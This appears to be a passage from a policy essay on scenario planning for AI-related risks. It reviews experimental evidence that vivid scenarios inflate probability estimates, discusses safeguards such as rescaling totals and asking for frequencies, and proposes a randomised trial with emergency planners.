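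Two countries are too few to show how much scenarios reduce accuracy. An event that did not happen may still have been likely, and Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995. But the probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, which is wrong whatever happened there. The result is awkward for governments because the best people to write an AI scenario are curious specialists, whose estimates may lose the most accuracy when they write one.

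### What trials of scenario planning found

Advocates of scenario planning most often present it as a cure for overconfidence. An overconfident official might be 90% sure that a supplier's outage would last between two and five days, when such outages commonly last much longer. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) proposed using one bias to counteract another. If a vivid story makes extreme outcomes seem more plausible, it should lead people to give wider ranges. Business students in his experiments gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins and market share.

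That study had no control group, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), so the students might have widened their ranges simply because they thought about the question again. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek that did have a control group, psychology students who had read scenarios were more confident, not less, in their forecasts of matters such as Chicago's murder rate. Wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the true figure more often.

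Meissner and Wulf reported a clearer benefit in 2013. In their experiment, also with students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example as lives saved instead of lives lost. The students also reported better decisions, but this is weaker evidence because people who have worked hard on a decision have an obvious reason to rate it highly.

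Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops in which company executives, transport officials and other specialists assessed real decisions about investing in American freight infrastructure over a 30-year horizon. In the first two workshops, each expert judged the investments before seeing any scenario, again after working through one, and a third time after discussing all the scenarios.

By the end, the experts had changed 55% of their judgements in the first workshop and 69% in the second, but the scenarios had neither reduced nor increased their overconfidence. Their overall confidence barely moved, and at the port that hosted the second workshop it averaged 81% both before and after.

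Experts' opinions tended to shift to fit the one scenario their group had considered. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it. This is partly circular, because the experts whose opinions changed had also voted on what was useful. Still, a ministry that shows its staff only the agent failure should expect them to favour whatever would help in that case. Experts changed their minds less often when they had been certain beforehand. At the port, they changed only 37% of the judgements they had been certain about, compared with 71% of all judgements.

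The third workshop produced the most encouraging result for stress testing. Its 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and more flexible ways of investing. After they saw several scenarios, support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while support for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%. Flexible plans are valuable when nobody knows which AI failure is coming. But none of the workshops had a control group, so a day of ordinary discussion might have had the same effect. Unlike a minister, the experts were also not accountable for their recommendations.

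The best-controlled evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in the tournament's first year, in which researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from the frequency of similar past events and to average several estimates.

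The researchers scored forecasts on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The table gives average scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, for volunteers who worked alone or in teams.

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | Team, first week | Team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

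Over the whole year, forecasters with scenario training did better than those with no training, and those with probability training did better still. This suggests that people can learn to imagine more futures without becoming worse forecasters, as long as they also learn to keep their probabilities consistent. The trial cannot show which part of the course helped.

It also cannot show whether the training would help with rare catastrophes. The score is the sum of the squared errors for each outcome. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0002 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000002. That difference would be too small to notice in the averages above, but it could determine whether a £20 million measure is worth buying.

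### Why scenarios can help planning and harm estimates

Most of these findings are compatible, because noticing a possibility and judging its likelihood are separate tasks. Suppose the pensions ministry thinks only of criminals and puts its yearly chance of missing a payment date at 1%. The true figure is 3%, because software faults and AI agents could also stop the payments. After a scenario exercise brings these other causes to mind, the ministry might raise its estimate to 3%, which would be an improvement, or to 8%, because each cause now seems so real.

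Either way, the ministry has learned that its backup needs to work when the cause is a faulty update. The inflated figure does harm when the ministry uses it to decide how much to spend, or when the Cabinet Office compares it with an estimate for flooding, for which nobody has written a story.

Leaving likelihoods out, as the Government Office for Science did with its five futures, only partly solves this, because readers will still form their own impressions of which future is coming. A minister who has just played through a disaster scenario may fund work on that risk ahead of a less vivid one that is ten times as likely.

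### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

*Dark Speculation* recommends that one group write a scenario and another estimate its likelihood, but this will not be enough. The forecasters in Istanbul and the physicians in Tel Aviv had not written the descriptions they judged, and the wording still misled them. The estimators should therefore get a one-sentence definition of the event and a list of alternatives, without the hour-by-hour script. None of these experiments compared separate teams with a single team.

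Using several scenarios makes one story less likely to dominate. The freight workshops partly support this, since the experts moved towards flexible options after seeing several. However, Tetlock's experts also considered many futures, and their probabilities added up to far more than 100%. Extra scenarios are useful for testing a plan, but they can make the estimates worse unless somebody checks the total. Officials who use a language model to draft scenarios should be especially careful, because it can add both futures and convincing detail in minutes.

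Checking the total is the easiest correction. If a set of exclusive outcomes adds up to 158%, officials can divide each estimate by 1.58, so that 30% becomes 19%. The set must include the outcome in which nothing goes wrong. Rescaling makes the figures consistent but not necessarily accurate, because some estimates may be more inflated than others. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which deals with the cause of the error. If officials describe the agent failure in ten steps, they should also spell out how the developer, its customers or the cyber agency might stop it.

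Officials may also get better answers by asking for frequencies ("In how many of 1,000 such years would this happen?") than by asking "How likely is this?" Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts judgements of frequency less than judgements of probability, and other experiments have found fewer conjunction errors with frequencies. This may help less with AI catastrophes, because 1,000 versions of next year are much harder to picture than 1,000 patients.

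Asking for estimates before anyone reads the scenario gives officials a baseline. Phadnis and colleagues did this to measure changes of opinion, but they did not test whether it improved the final judgements. Officials should not automatically prefer the first estimate, since the estimators may have overlooked something important. They should keep both figures and ask for the reason behind any change. "I had forgotten that our backup uses the same cloud company" is a good reason to raise an estimate. If the only reason is that the exercise felt realistic, officials should return to the first figure.

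Training has the best evidence of these safeguards, because the tournament tested it with random assignment and scored the forecasts against real events. Before each assessment, a department could give its estimators a course in probability, which would take about an hour.

### The missing test of preparedness

None of these experiments measured whether a scenario exercise left an organisation better prepared for a rare disaster. Many of the participants were students, most of the tasks took a day or less, and the researchers usually measured opinions. Even the freight study, which used real experts and real investments, did not track which projects the agencies built or how long the experts' change of mind lasted.

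A government could run a better trial with its local emergency planners. It could randomly choose half the planning groups to work through the agent failure and give the other half the same time and money to improve their plans in the usual way. Six months later, every group would face an unannounced exercise with a different cause, such as a failed software update. Observers who did not know which groups had used the scenario would record how long each group took to find out who was affected, put someone in charge and restore essential services.

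A country may have only a few dozen such groups, so the trial would detect only a large improvement. A group that does well in an exercise may also still fail in a disaster. But the trial would measure the outcome governments want from a stress test, and the groups that had not used the scenario could work through it afterwards.
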